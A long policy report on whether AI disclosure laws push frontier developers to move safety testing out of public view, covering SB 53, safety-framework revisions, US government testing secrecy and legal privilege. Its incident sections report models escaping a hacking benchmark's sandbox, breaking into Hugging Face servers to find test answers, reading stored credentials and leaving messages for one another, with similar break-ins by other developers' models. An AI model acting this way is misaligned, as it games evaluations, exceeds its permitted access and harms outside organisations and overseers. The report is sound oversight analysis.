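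Some employers may have changed how recruiters used a tool's scores so that the tool would fall outside the law's definition, rather than just interpreting the definition to exclude their existing practice. To detect such changes, researchers would need to know how the same employers made hiring decisions before and after July 2023, which none of these studies shows.

Non-compliance was probably substantial as well, since state auditors found 17 potential violations among the 32 companies they checked. But these violations are unproven, one company may account for several of them, and the sample is too small to estimate a rate for the city's thousands of employers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy paper based on the same interviews with auditors, warns that companies may treat weak penalties as a cost of doing business or wait to see whether anyone enforces the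 law.

### Which lessons apply to frontier developers?

Outsiders couldn't tell which employers New York City's Local Law 144 covered. This is much less of a problem with frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and they can't sell a major model without the public noticing. A missing transparency report would therefore be obvious. California's duty to publish is also harder to avoid, since a developer would have to keep its model from customers, whereas an employer can leave the scope of Local Law 144 by giving a score less weight.

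But outsiders can still face null compliance when a developer decides privately how a definition applies to its own work. Under SB 53, for example, the developer decides whether an update substantially changes a model and whether a test was part of its safety framework. If it publishes nothing about an update or a test, readers can't tell whether it was required to publish, even though they know the law covers the company.

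SB 53 also gives developers more freedom over what they test. Local Law 144 prescribes the impact ratio, so researchers could combine results from many employers and notice how few were below 0.8. A frontier developer can choose most of its own tests and measures, so it may be able to avoid getting an unfavourable result without hiding one.

The fear of lawsuits probably carries over to AI developers. Like an employer with a bad audit, a developer might decide that an SB 53 fine, which is small relative to its revenue, would cost less than giving plaintiffs evidence.

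Enforcement may be even harder for frontier AI. New York City's law required employers to post their audits on their websites, but city officials still missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found at the same companies. California officials who receive a confidential summary of internal-use risks would have to notice what the developer left out.

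## Have frontier AI developers moved testing or models out of public view?

Nobody has yet documented a case in which a frontier developer hid a test or kept a model in-house to avoid SB 53 or the EU's rules. Developers do keep a great deal private, and in 2026 some used powerful models that the public couldn't use. But they also disclosed test results and accidents that no law seems to have required them to disclose. The evidence covers a short period, because SB 53 has applied only since January 1, 2026, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2.

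### What developers published before the laws

Developers published safety results before any law required it. Bengio and colleagues say developers commonly put the results of pre-release tests in a system card or a similar "model card". But each company decided when and how much to publish. In 2025 Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

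Companies also reported different kinds of test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of a model before its developer adds safeguards from tests of the safeguards themselves. The first kind shows what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed. OpenAI had reported both kinds for its o1 model, Anthropic only the first for Claude 3.5, Google only the second for Gemini 1.5, and the Chinese company DeepSeek neither for R1. Researchers looking for displacement therefore have no common baseline.

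AI companies' overall openness seems to have been falling before SB 53 took effect. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, many of them unrelated to safety tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. xAI, scored for the first time, got 14 out of 100. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the index's researchers dropped from 74% to 30%.

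Part of this decline comes from the researchers changing the index's indicators and raising the standard for several of them. Companies' reactions to laws they expected may also have contributed, but probably not much, because in the index companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models, and SB 53 doesn't require them to publish any of these.

The index does not yet have an "after" measurement. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) still reported the 2025 scores. It notes that companies that signed the EU's code of practice tend to score slightly higher, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

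### System cards since January 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to publish system cards for new models, and Anthropic's have become more complete in at least one respect. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers tests of the finished model with its safeguards and of a version without them, which are both kinds of test that Bowen and colleagues asked for. SB 53 probably didn't cause this improvement, because it doesn't specify which version of a model a developer has to test.

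Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of Google DeepMind's, Meta's or xAI's system cards from before and after the law, or to have counted the redactions in any of the five companies' cards. So a company could have started removing more material in January 2026 without outsiders noticing.

Companies can respond to a disclosure law by publishing very little, as OpenAI and Google did under another California law, AB 2013. The law took effect on the same day as SB 53 and requires developers to describe the data they use to train their models. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI posted a short document describing its data in general terms, such as "publicly available data" and data from partners. Google posted a similarly brief statement that covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

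A developer that can satisfy a disclosure duty with a few vague paragraphs has little reason to move its tests elsewhere, because changing what a system card says is much easier than changing who runs a test or giving up a model's sales. This may be why displacement is hard to find.

### Have safety frameworks become weaker?

Developers' safety frameworks were already vague when SB 53 made them binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Many of the commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

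*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of these documents commitment by commitment and checks whether the company's own changelog or announcement disclosed each change. In eight revisions by six companies, 64% of the material changes were not disclosed this way. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention, such as a statement that "procedural commitments" had changed, counts as disclosure.

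Some of the undisclosed changes affect outside testing. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In the next version, this became an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. Across all the traced revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were more likely to stay silent about weakening a commitment (70%) than about strengthening one (52%).

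Zhu found that 60% of changes went unannounced in the three revisions completed before January 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterwards. A rise after that date could be a sign of displacement, but Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions. The two groups also contain mostly different companies, with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

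The study has other limits. Language models did most of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The rates also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. But Anthropic published no such copy for its largest revision, to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which 58 of 86 material changes went unannounced.

xAI published no account of its changes at all. Its framework changed in 44 material ways between December 2025 and June 2026, and 24 of those weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If SB 53 covers xAI, its failure to justify these changes publicly could be a breach. However, as Zhu points out, the law doesn't define the "material modification" that requires a justification.

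SB 53 has led to at least one new public document. In December 2025 Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, in which it promises a changelog and justifications within 30 days, in almost the same words as the law. Anthropic moved some commitments on security audits into this framework from its older policy, without telling readers of that policy where they had gone. It has since replaced the framework three times and withdrawn the earlier texts, so readers can't check its account of what changed.

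### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex can't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

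OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it has no definitive test of how long a model can work alone and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for working autonomously. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke a promise without hiding a result. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published the framework, the risk rating and the reasoning behind its decision. Such accusations could weaken disclosure, because a company accused of breaking a specific commitment may make its next one less specific. Zhu's collection, from September 2026, contains no later numbered version of OpenAI's framework, so there is no clear sign of this so far.

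### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It gave access only to a limited set of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. To outsiders, this could look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

Anthropic gave security as its reason. In its tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic's partners could use that ability to repair software, but attackers could use it too. Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision.

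Anthropic's decision not to sell the model generally is poor evidence that mandatory disclosure pushes testing or models out of public view, mainly because the company published the test results anyway. The system card runs to more than 240 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling generally. It covers weapons, hacking and the model's tendency to misbehave. It also includes tests for political bias and child safety, which Anthropic acknowledged were less relevant for a model with so few users.

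Anthropic probably had to publish some of this, because even a release to a few partners counts as deployment under SB 53. But the card covered much more than the summaries of catastrophic-risk tests that the law requires, including harmful actions by early versions used inside the company and problems Anthropic had found in its own safety processes.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The public card appeared six weeks later, and until then SB 53 gave the public no right to know how the model had performed.

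Anthropic later released a successor more widely. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of a system card covering both models, thezvi called Fable 5 the best model then available to the public. Developers have continued to restrict releases where hacking is the main concern. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users in November 2026.

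### Models that stay inside the company

Concern about internal models predates SB 53. In its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the safety organisation Apollo Research warned about companies using advanced AI internally with little outside oversight. Charnock and colleagues cite the report for several of the dangers, such as a model with privileged access tampering with the training of its successors, or a few insiders gaining power that nobody outside the company can check.

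In 2026 the public learned by accident about one of several research models that OpenAI had been training and never intended to release. The model was mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal-only prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company has since restricted access to it. Without the break-in, nothing in SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the public that the model existed.

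There is no evidence that OpenAI kept the model internal because of the law. Companies build prototypes to try out ideas, and they would keep most of them internal regardless of the rules.

Showing displacement would require evidence that developers were keeping more models in-house, or keeping them there longer, than they did before 2026. Six weeks passed between first internal use and publication for Mythos Preview, but nobody seems to have collected enough comparable figures to show a trend. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how much of their internal computing goes to unreleased models. If developers had done so since 2024, outsiders could have looked for a jump when the laws took effect.

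Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the outside evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. None could veto the final report. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements that let companies approve certain reports before publication. The companies did this after SB 53 took effect, though the law didn't require it.

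But the companies kept considerable control. They could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also withdraw without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its assessment. It also says it needs good relationships with the companies to do its work.

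Charnock and colleagues, citing earlier work by METR, warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance may discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. This is the deterred testing that the economic models predict, but the paper doesn't describe a company that has examined itself less for this reason.

### The testing accidents of 2026

The July break-in began while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

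Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool OpenAI uses for security monitoring.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to and leaving messages for one another. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant this was. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected the alarm to the break-in on July 20 and told the public the next day.

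OpenAI therefore acted quickly once it knew about the incident, but only after the victim had gone public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have disclosed it otherwise. The account it published on August 26 included the missed warnings from May and extracts from the models' reasoning, and came with a full technical report.

Axios reports that within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems, in a case reported by *The Indian Express*. OpenAI also described accidents in tests run by outside evaluators. In one, the contractor Irregular had set up its tests incorrectly and left the models connected to the public internet.

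These voluntary disclosures suggest that developers aren't determined to keep their tests out of view, though many of the accidents involved other organisations, which might have discovered and announced them anyway. According to CNA, outside researchers have since identified further incidents that allegedly involve agents linked to OpenAI. Whether a company discloses accidents that never leave its own network is a better test of its openness. The Mythos Preview card describes a few cases of early internal versions misbehaving, but outsiders don't know how many such cases developers leave out.

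### Did any law require these disclosures?

No law seems to have required the companies to tell the public about these accidents. CNA reported in September that US law imposes no broad duty to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model when that behaviour hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. State laws require notice when certain personal data leaks, but OpenAI said the July events didn't affect its customers' data.

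According to Pho (2026), California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the OpenAI break-in. Even if the models' behaviour had counted as reportable deception, the report would have gone to the state in confidence. Legislators who receive such reports may get copies with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025).

European rules might have required a report in some of these cases, but to the AI Office and in confidence.

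| What became public in 2026 | Did a law require publication? |
|---|---|
| Test results for Claude Mythos Preview | Probably, but only a summary of the catastrophic-risk tests |
| METR's assessment of four companies' internal models | No |
| OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in | No known duty |
| Break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google | No general duty; securities or data-breach rules could apply to some cases |

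Accidents that companies could have kept private, or at most reported to officials, became public, which is the opposite of displacement. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that in August OpenAI even asked for SB 53 to be amended to "expand safeguards". That is weak evidence of the company's motives, because supporting new rules after an accident is also good public relations.

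### Chinese developers publish less

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models.

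The companies may have run tests privately. They may also have given some information to the government, since China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of services to the public that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. An assessment filed with a regulator wouldn't appear in SemiAnalysis's count.

The count shows that companies can publish very little even when they have no Californian disclosure duty to avoid. It doesn't show that SB 53 makes American companies more open, because they were already publishing system cards voluntarily. The comparison is also uneven, because the 857 releases over almost six years must include many minor models and variants, while people usually judge American developers by the reports on their flagship models.

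Chinese developers could in principle serve as the comparison group that a proper estimate needs. Researchers would have to count only flagship releases, in both China and the United States, and calculate how many came with safety results each year, because a pooled total for 2021 to 2026 can't show whether anything changed in January 2026. They would also need to exclude any Chinese company that SB 53 or the EU's rules cover.

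### Can anyone identify an effect of the laws yet?

The only reasonably clear effect of the laws is new paperwork, such as Anthropic's compliance framework, whose wording follows the statute. There is no good estimate of whether the laws have increased or reduced the number of tests developers run or publish.

Other explanations account for most of the secrecy. Security is a convincing reason to restrict a model that can break into operating systems, and the published results for Mythos Preview support it. Competition probably explains much of the silence about training data and computing power, which began before SB 53. Writing a detailed report also takes staff time, and holding back a large model can save the cost of running it for millions of users. Developers have also faced investigations over the accidents since the summer, so their lawyers have good reason to recommend saying less.

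These explanations are hard to separate because they all apply to the same few companies at the same time. The period before enforcement is also an imperfect baseline, because companies had months to adjust after the EU published its code of practice in July 2025 and California's governor signed SB 53 that autumn. Any change that followed the Commission's new powers in August 2026 would also be hard to distinguish from the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier.

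If a developer cancelled a test, or decided never to release a model, because of what it would have to publish, the public record would not show it. This would be the most worrying kind of displacement and the hardest to detect. The confidential summaries in California might reveal it, but only officials can read them. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment of internal models in late 2026. If one of the four companies is missing from the second round, outsiders will at least be able to ask why.

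## Why did US government testing of AI models stop being public?

The US government made its AI testing more secret while AI companies were voluntarily disclosing accidents. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the federal testing centre to stop publishing its results. In October, the government refused to release the rules it now uses to review new models. Disclosure laws probably had nothing to do with either decision.

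### The testing centre and its agreements

The centre is part of NIST, the standards agency inside the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its main role stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the centre's tasks then included leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

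CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so some testing could be kept secret before the president ordered any secrecy.

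The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. When CAISI published a result, it did so voluntarily.

### How many results did CAISI publish?

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but the public could read only about five.

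Two of the five evaluations were joint pre-release tests with the UK's AISI. Both appear in a list of updates that NIST had online in early June, and both date from before the US institute was renamed CAISI in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers with agreements. The other three are NIST evaluations of Chinese models: *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (model tested in November 2025), and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026).

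Five published reports out of 40 evaluations is one in eight, but the true share may be lower. NIST's total seems to cover only evaluations under its agreements with developers, and CAISI didn't need an agreement to test a Chinese model that anyone could download. If so, reports on those models should be excluded, and the public saw two evaluations out of more than 40, or less than 5%. The count of published reports could also be slightly too low, because NIST's list left out the Kimi K2 report and may have left out others. Developers can also describe CAISI's tests in their own system cards.

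For about a year before it was reportedly told to stop, CAISI seems to have published evaluations only of Chinese models. Most of its work on American models had never been public.

The reports CAISI did publish were useful. Its results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, gave customers a less favorable picture than the developer's own report. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests in advance, put it about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 74% on a public programming benchmark, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

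### What Executive Order 14409 changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

A classified process measures models' hacking abilities and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A separate, voluntary framework governs the review of those models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.

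The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. They have to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

The order is the best-documented part of this change, but the secrecy that followed went further than the order required. The order classifies only the benchmarking of cyber capabilities, and it allows agencies to share those assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not classify the voluntary framework or require CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI's reports also covered mathematics, natural sciences and other subjects that have little to do with hacking.

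### The reported instruction to stop publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The article, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models internally and that the White House had made it remove the May announcement of its new agreements.

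A White House spokeswoman replied that the administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and no written version has become public.

Members of Congress have complained about the halt, but their letters aren't independent evidence of it because they cite press reports. In an August 13 letter, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to explain by September 1 what justified blocking CAISI's reports.

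CAISI still published some test results in July. On July 17 it released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparing the model with American and Chinese rivals (NIST, 2026). Later that month CAISI and AISI published preliminary results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop cyberattacks during the tests. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt, or they may have lifted it for a while. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

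National security may be only part of the explanation. The Journal's sources also described a struggle over who would control model testing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, meanwhile, was asking the government to strengthen CAISI. Security concerns and the desire for control could both have motivated the halt, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each mattered.

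### The framework that officials won't release

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. However, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

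The next day, government staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Three sources told the news site Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require publication, and that companies outside the process would have to guess at the rules.

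The framework is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or gaining early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The government had also just shown that it could act without a voluntary agreement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export-control powers against Anthropic, which suspended worldwide access to two of its models within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

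Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four federal bodies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal authority for the programme. It expressly doesn't ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

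In mid-September the group narrowed its request as part of the case. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had struck an agreement that month, but that the administration then declined to hand over the key documents. The refusal came in a letter dated October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the attached index of 30 records, which total 60 pages:

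- a seven-page document from July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft from May of an executive order on AI security, which the government treats as the record of its legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The government withheld every page. For the framework, it relied partly on FOIA's national security exemption, which protects classified information. This seems to conflict with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials could have classified it since then, or it could contain some classified passages. They would normally black out such passages and release the rest, but they wrote that no part of any record could reasonably be separated out. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

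The lawsuit led the government to document its refusal to release the framework, which had previously been known only from anonymous reports. The public now knows that the framework exists, how long it is and the government's grounds for withholding it, but not which companies take part, which models it covers or what developers have to do.

### Who supervises the centre now?

On November 8, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

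There is better evidence that the centre is weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted days in April 2026, and his replacement left after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since then.

Some critics fear that White House supervision could lead officials to alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders cannot test either prediction while the centre publishes nothing.

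### Is there a good case for secrecy?

The administration has a reasonable argument for keeping some of its testing secret. Details of a hacking test could help attackers, and published questions could end up in training data. If the government published the exact threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

Whether to publish the names of the trusted partners is a harder question. Officials say the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Foreign spies could also use a public list to choose which organisations to break into for early access to a powerful model. But without the list, outsiders cannot check whether the government is favouring its friends.

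The administration hasn't publicly made this argument in any detail. Its October letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" but doesn't make clear how a seven-page description of a voluntary procedure would do so.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which leaves room to withhold sensitive results.

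The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, usually worries about too much regulation, but it also wants the framework made public. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that a government evaluation is meant to give people a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that it can't do this if nobody knows the criteria or the results. People may suspect that a model passed or failed because of its maker's political connections. Londoño would withhold anything that could help a cyberattack, but would publish the criteria and the definition of a covered model.

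That seems broadly right, though a full definition might have to include the classified threshold. The government could describe the definition in general terms, for instance which kinds of hacking ability count, without giving the score. It could also publish the time limits, the rules for choosing partners and how a developer can dispute a decision, and none of this information would help anyone attack a computer.

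Governments have already published results on AI models' hacking abilities without revealing how the hacks work. AISI reported how often Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks, and CAISI's July report on Kimi K3 compared its ability to develop exploits with that of other models. If the US government can safely publish such a comparison for a Chinese model, it needs a specific reason to withhold one for an American model. Such a reason might exist, since a model that is more capable or still unreleased may pose a greater risk, but officials haven't given one.

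After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy objects that researchers working on ways to prevent a repeat can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

### Was this displacement?

No disclosure duty caused these events, so they don't fit the definition of displacement, although they resemble it. Neither federal law nor its agreements with developers required CAISI to publish its evaluations. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers, not to federal agencies.

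The new executive order and officials' alarm about AI hacking fit the timing of the change much better than the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) does. FOIA requires federal agencies to release records on request, with exceptions, but it has been in force since the 1960s, so it can't explain why CAISI published a report in May 2026 and reportedly had orders to stop publishing in June.

Much of what is now secret was never public. Officials withheld the new voluntary framework and most of the 40 or so evaluations from the start. In 2026 the public lost only a small series of reports, the recent ones about Chinese models, and the prospect of more.

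There is no evidence that any developer encouraged the change to avoid state disclosure laws. The reported instruction came from government officials, and OpenAI, the company most visibly involved, was lobbying on CAISI's behalf. Developers could in theory have had a motive, because SB 53 allows redactions for national security and a developer might prefer to have an embarrassing weakness tested in a classified setting.

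The federal framework also does not remove a developer's duties under SB 53. A developer that gives a model to trusted partners for their own use probably still has to publish a transparency report, even if the government's results remain classified.

Officials may have found it easier to stop publishing CAISI's reports because no law required publication. They could stop without changing a law or explaining why. A statutory duty would at least have forced them to claim an exemption, as they had to in the FOIA case. But that case also shows that a duty achieves little when the exemption is broad and no court has yet examined it.

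### Reading secrecy elsewhere

The executive order makes the effects of SB 53 harder to measure. Suppose a researcher finds in 2027 that developers' system cards contain fewer results from government tests than they did in 2025. SB 53 could have caused the drop, since it took effect in between. The executive order came in the same period and could also have caused it, because developers can't publish classified results even if they want to.

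The researcher could partly separate the possible causes by comparing subjects. The order classifies benchmarks for hacking but doesn't mention biological weapons, while SB 53 covers both. If developers published fewer of their own hacking results but just as many on biological weapons, federal secrecy would be the more likely cause. If both fell, SB 53 would be a more plausible cause, though so would the fear of lawsuits. Government results would be less useful for this comparison because the reported halt applied to all of CAISI's assessments.

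## Do disputes move into private channels when results become public?

Published test results can help someone who sues an AI developer. For example, if criminals attacked a hospital through a weakness that the developer had reported in a system card, the developer could pay the hospital early in return for silence or rely on a contract that sends disputes to a private arbitrator. It could also have its lawyers run the investigation so that outsiders can't easily obtain the findings.

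Publication can also bring disputes into the open. People learn that they have a claim, and a company whose failure is already public gains less from a quiet settlement. The main AI disputes of 2026 came into the open, although much of the evidence in them is still confidential.

### What legal privilege protects

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. If engineers saw a model break out of its test environment, they can't refuse to say so under oath just because they told the company's lawyer first. But the company may be able to withhold their written analysis of why the controls failed if the lawyer asked for it.

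A company usually can't withhold a report from its opponents in a lawsuit if it would have commissioned the report anyway for business reasons. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the firm's work. The bank already had a contract with the firm for similar work and had shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees.

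By the same reasoning, a developer would struggle to claim privilege for tests it runs before every release. It would have a better chance with an investigation after an accident, especially if few people saw the report. Privilege therefore gives a developer a reason to keep its findings from regulators, outside evaluators and even its own engineers.

### Doctors who stopped settling

In 1990 the US government opened the National Practitioner Data Bank, a central record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Insurers must report any malpractice payment they make on a doctor's behalf, whether it follows a settlement or a court judgment. Hospitals must check the data bank when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards. The reports are confidential, so the public can't look up a doctor, but the data bank still shows how people behave when the outcome of a dispute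 goes on a record that matters to them.

*Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims* (Waters, Studdert and colleagues, 2003) compared claims from before and after the data bank opened. Doctors and their insurers became less likely to settle, especially for payments under $50,000. If a public record simply drove people to settle quietly, settlements should have become more likely.

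This happens because a settlement creates a report, while a doctor who wins in court has nothing reported. Suppose an insurer can settle a weak claim for $20,000. Fighting it would cost $40,000 in legal fees, plus a 10% chance of losing another $150,000, for an average of $55,000. Without the data bank, settling is cheaper. Now suppose a report does $50,000 of harm to the doctor's career. Settling then costs the doctor and insurer a combined $70,000, while fighting costs them $60,000 on average, since a loss would also be reported. Fighting is now cheaper. The same $50,000 would rarely change the decision in a strong claim worth several hundred thousand dollars, which may be why the effect was concentrated in small payments.

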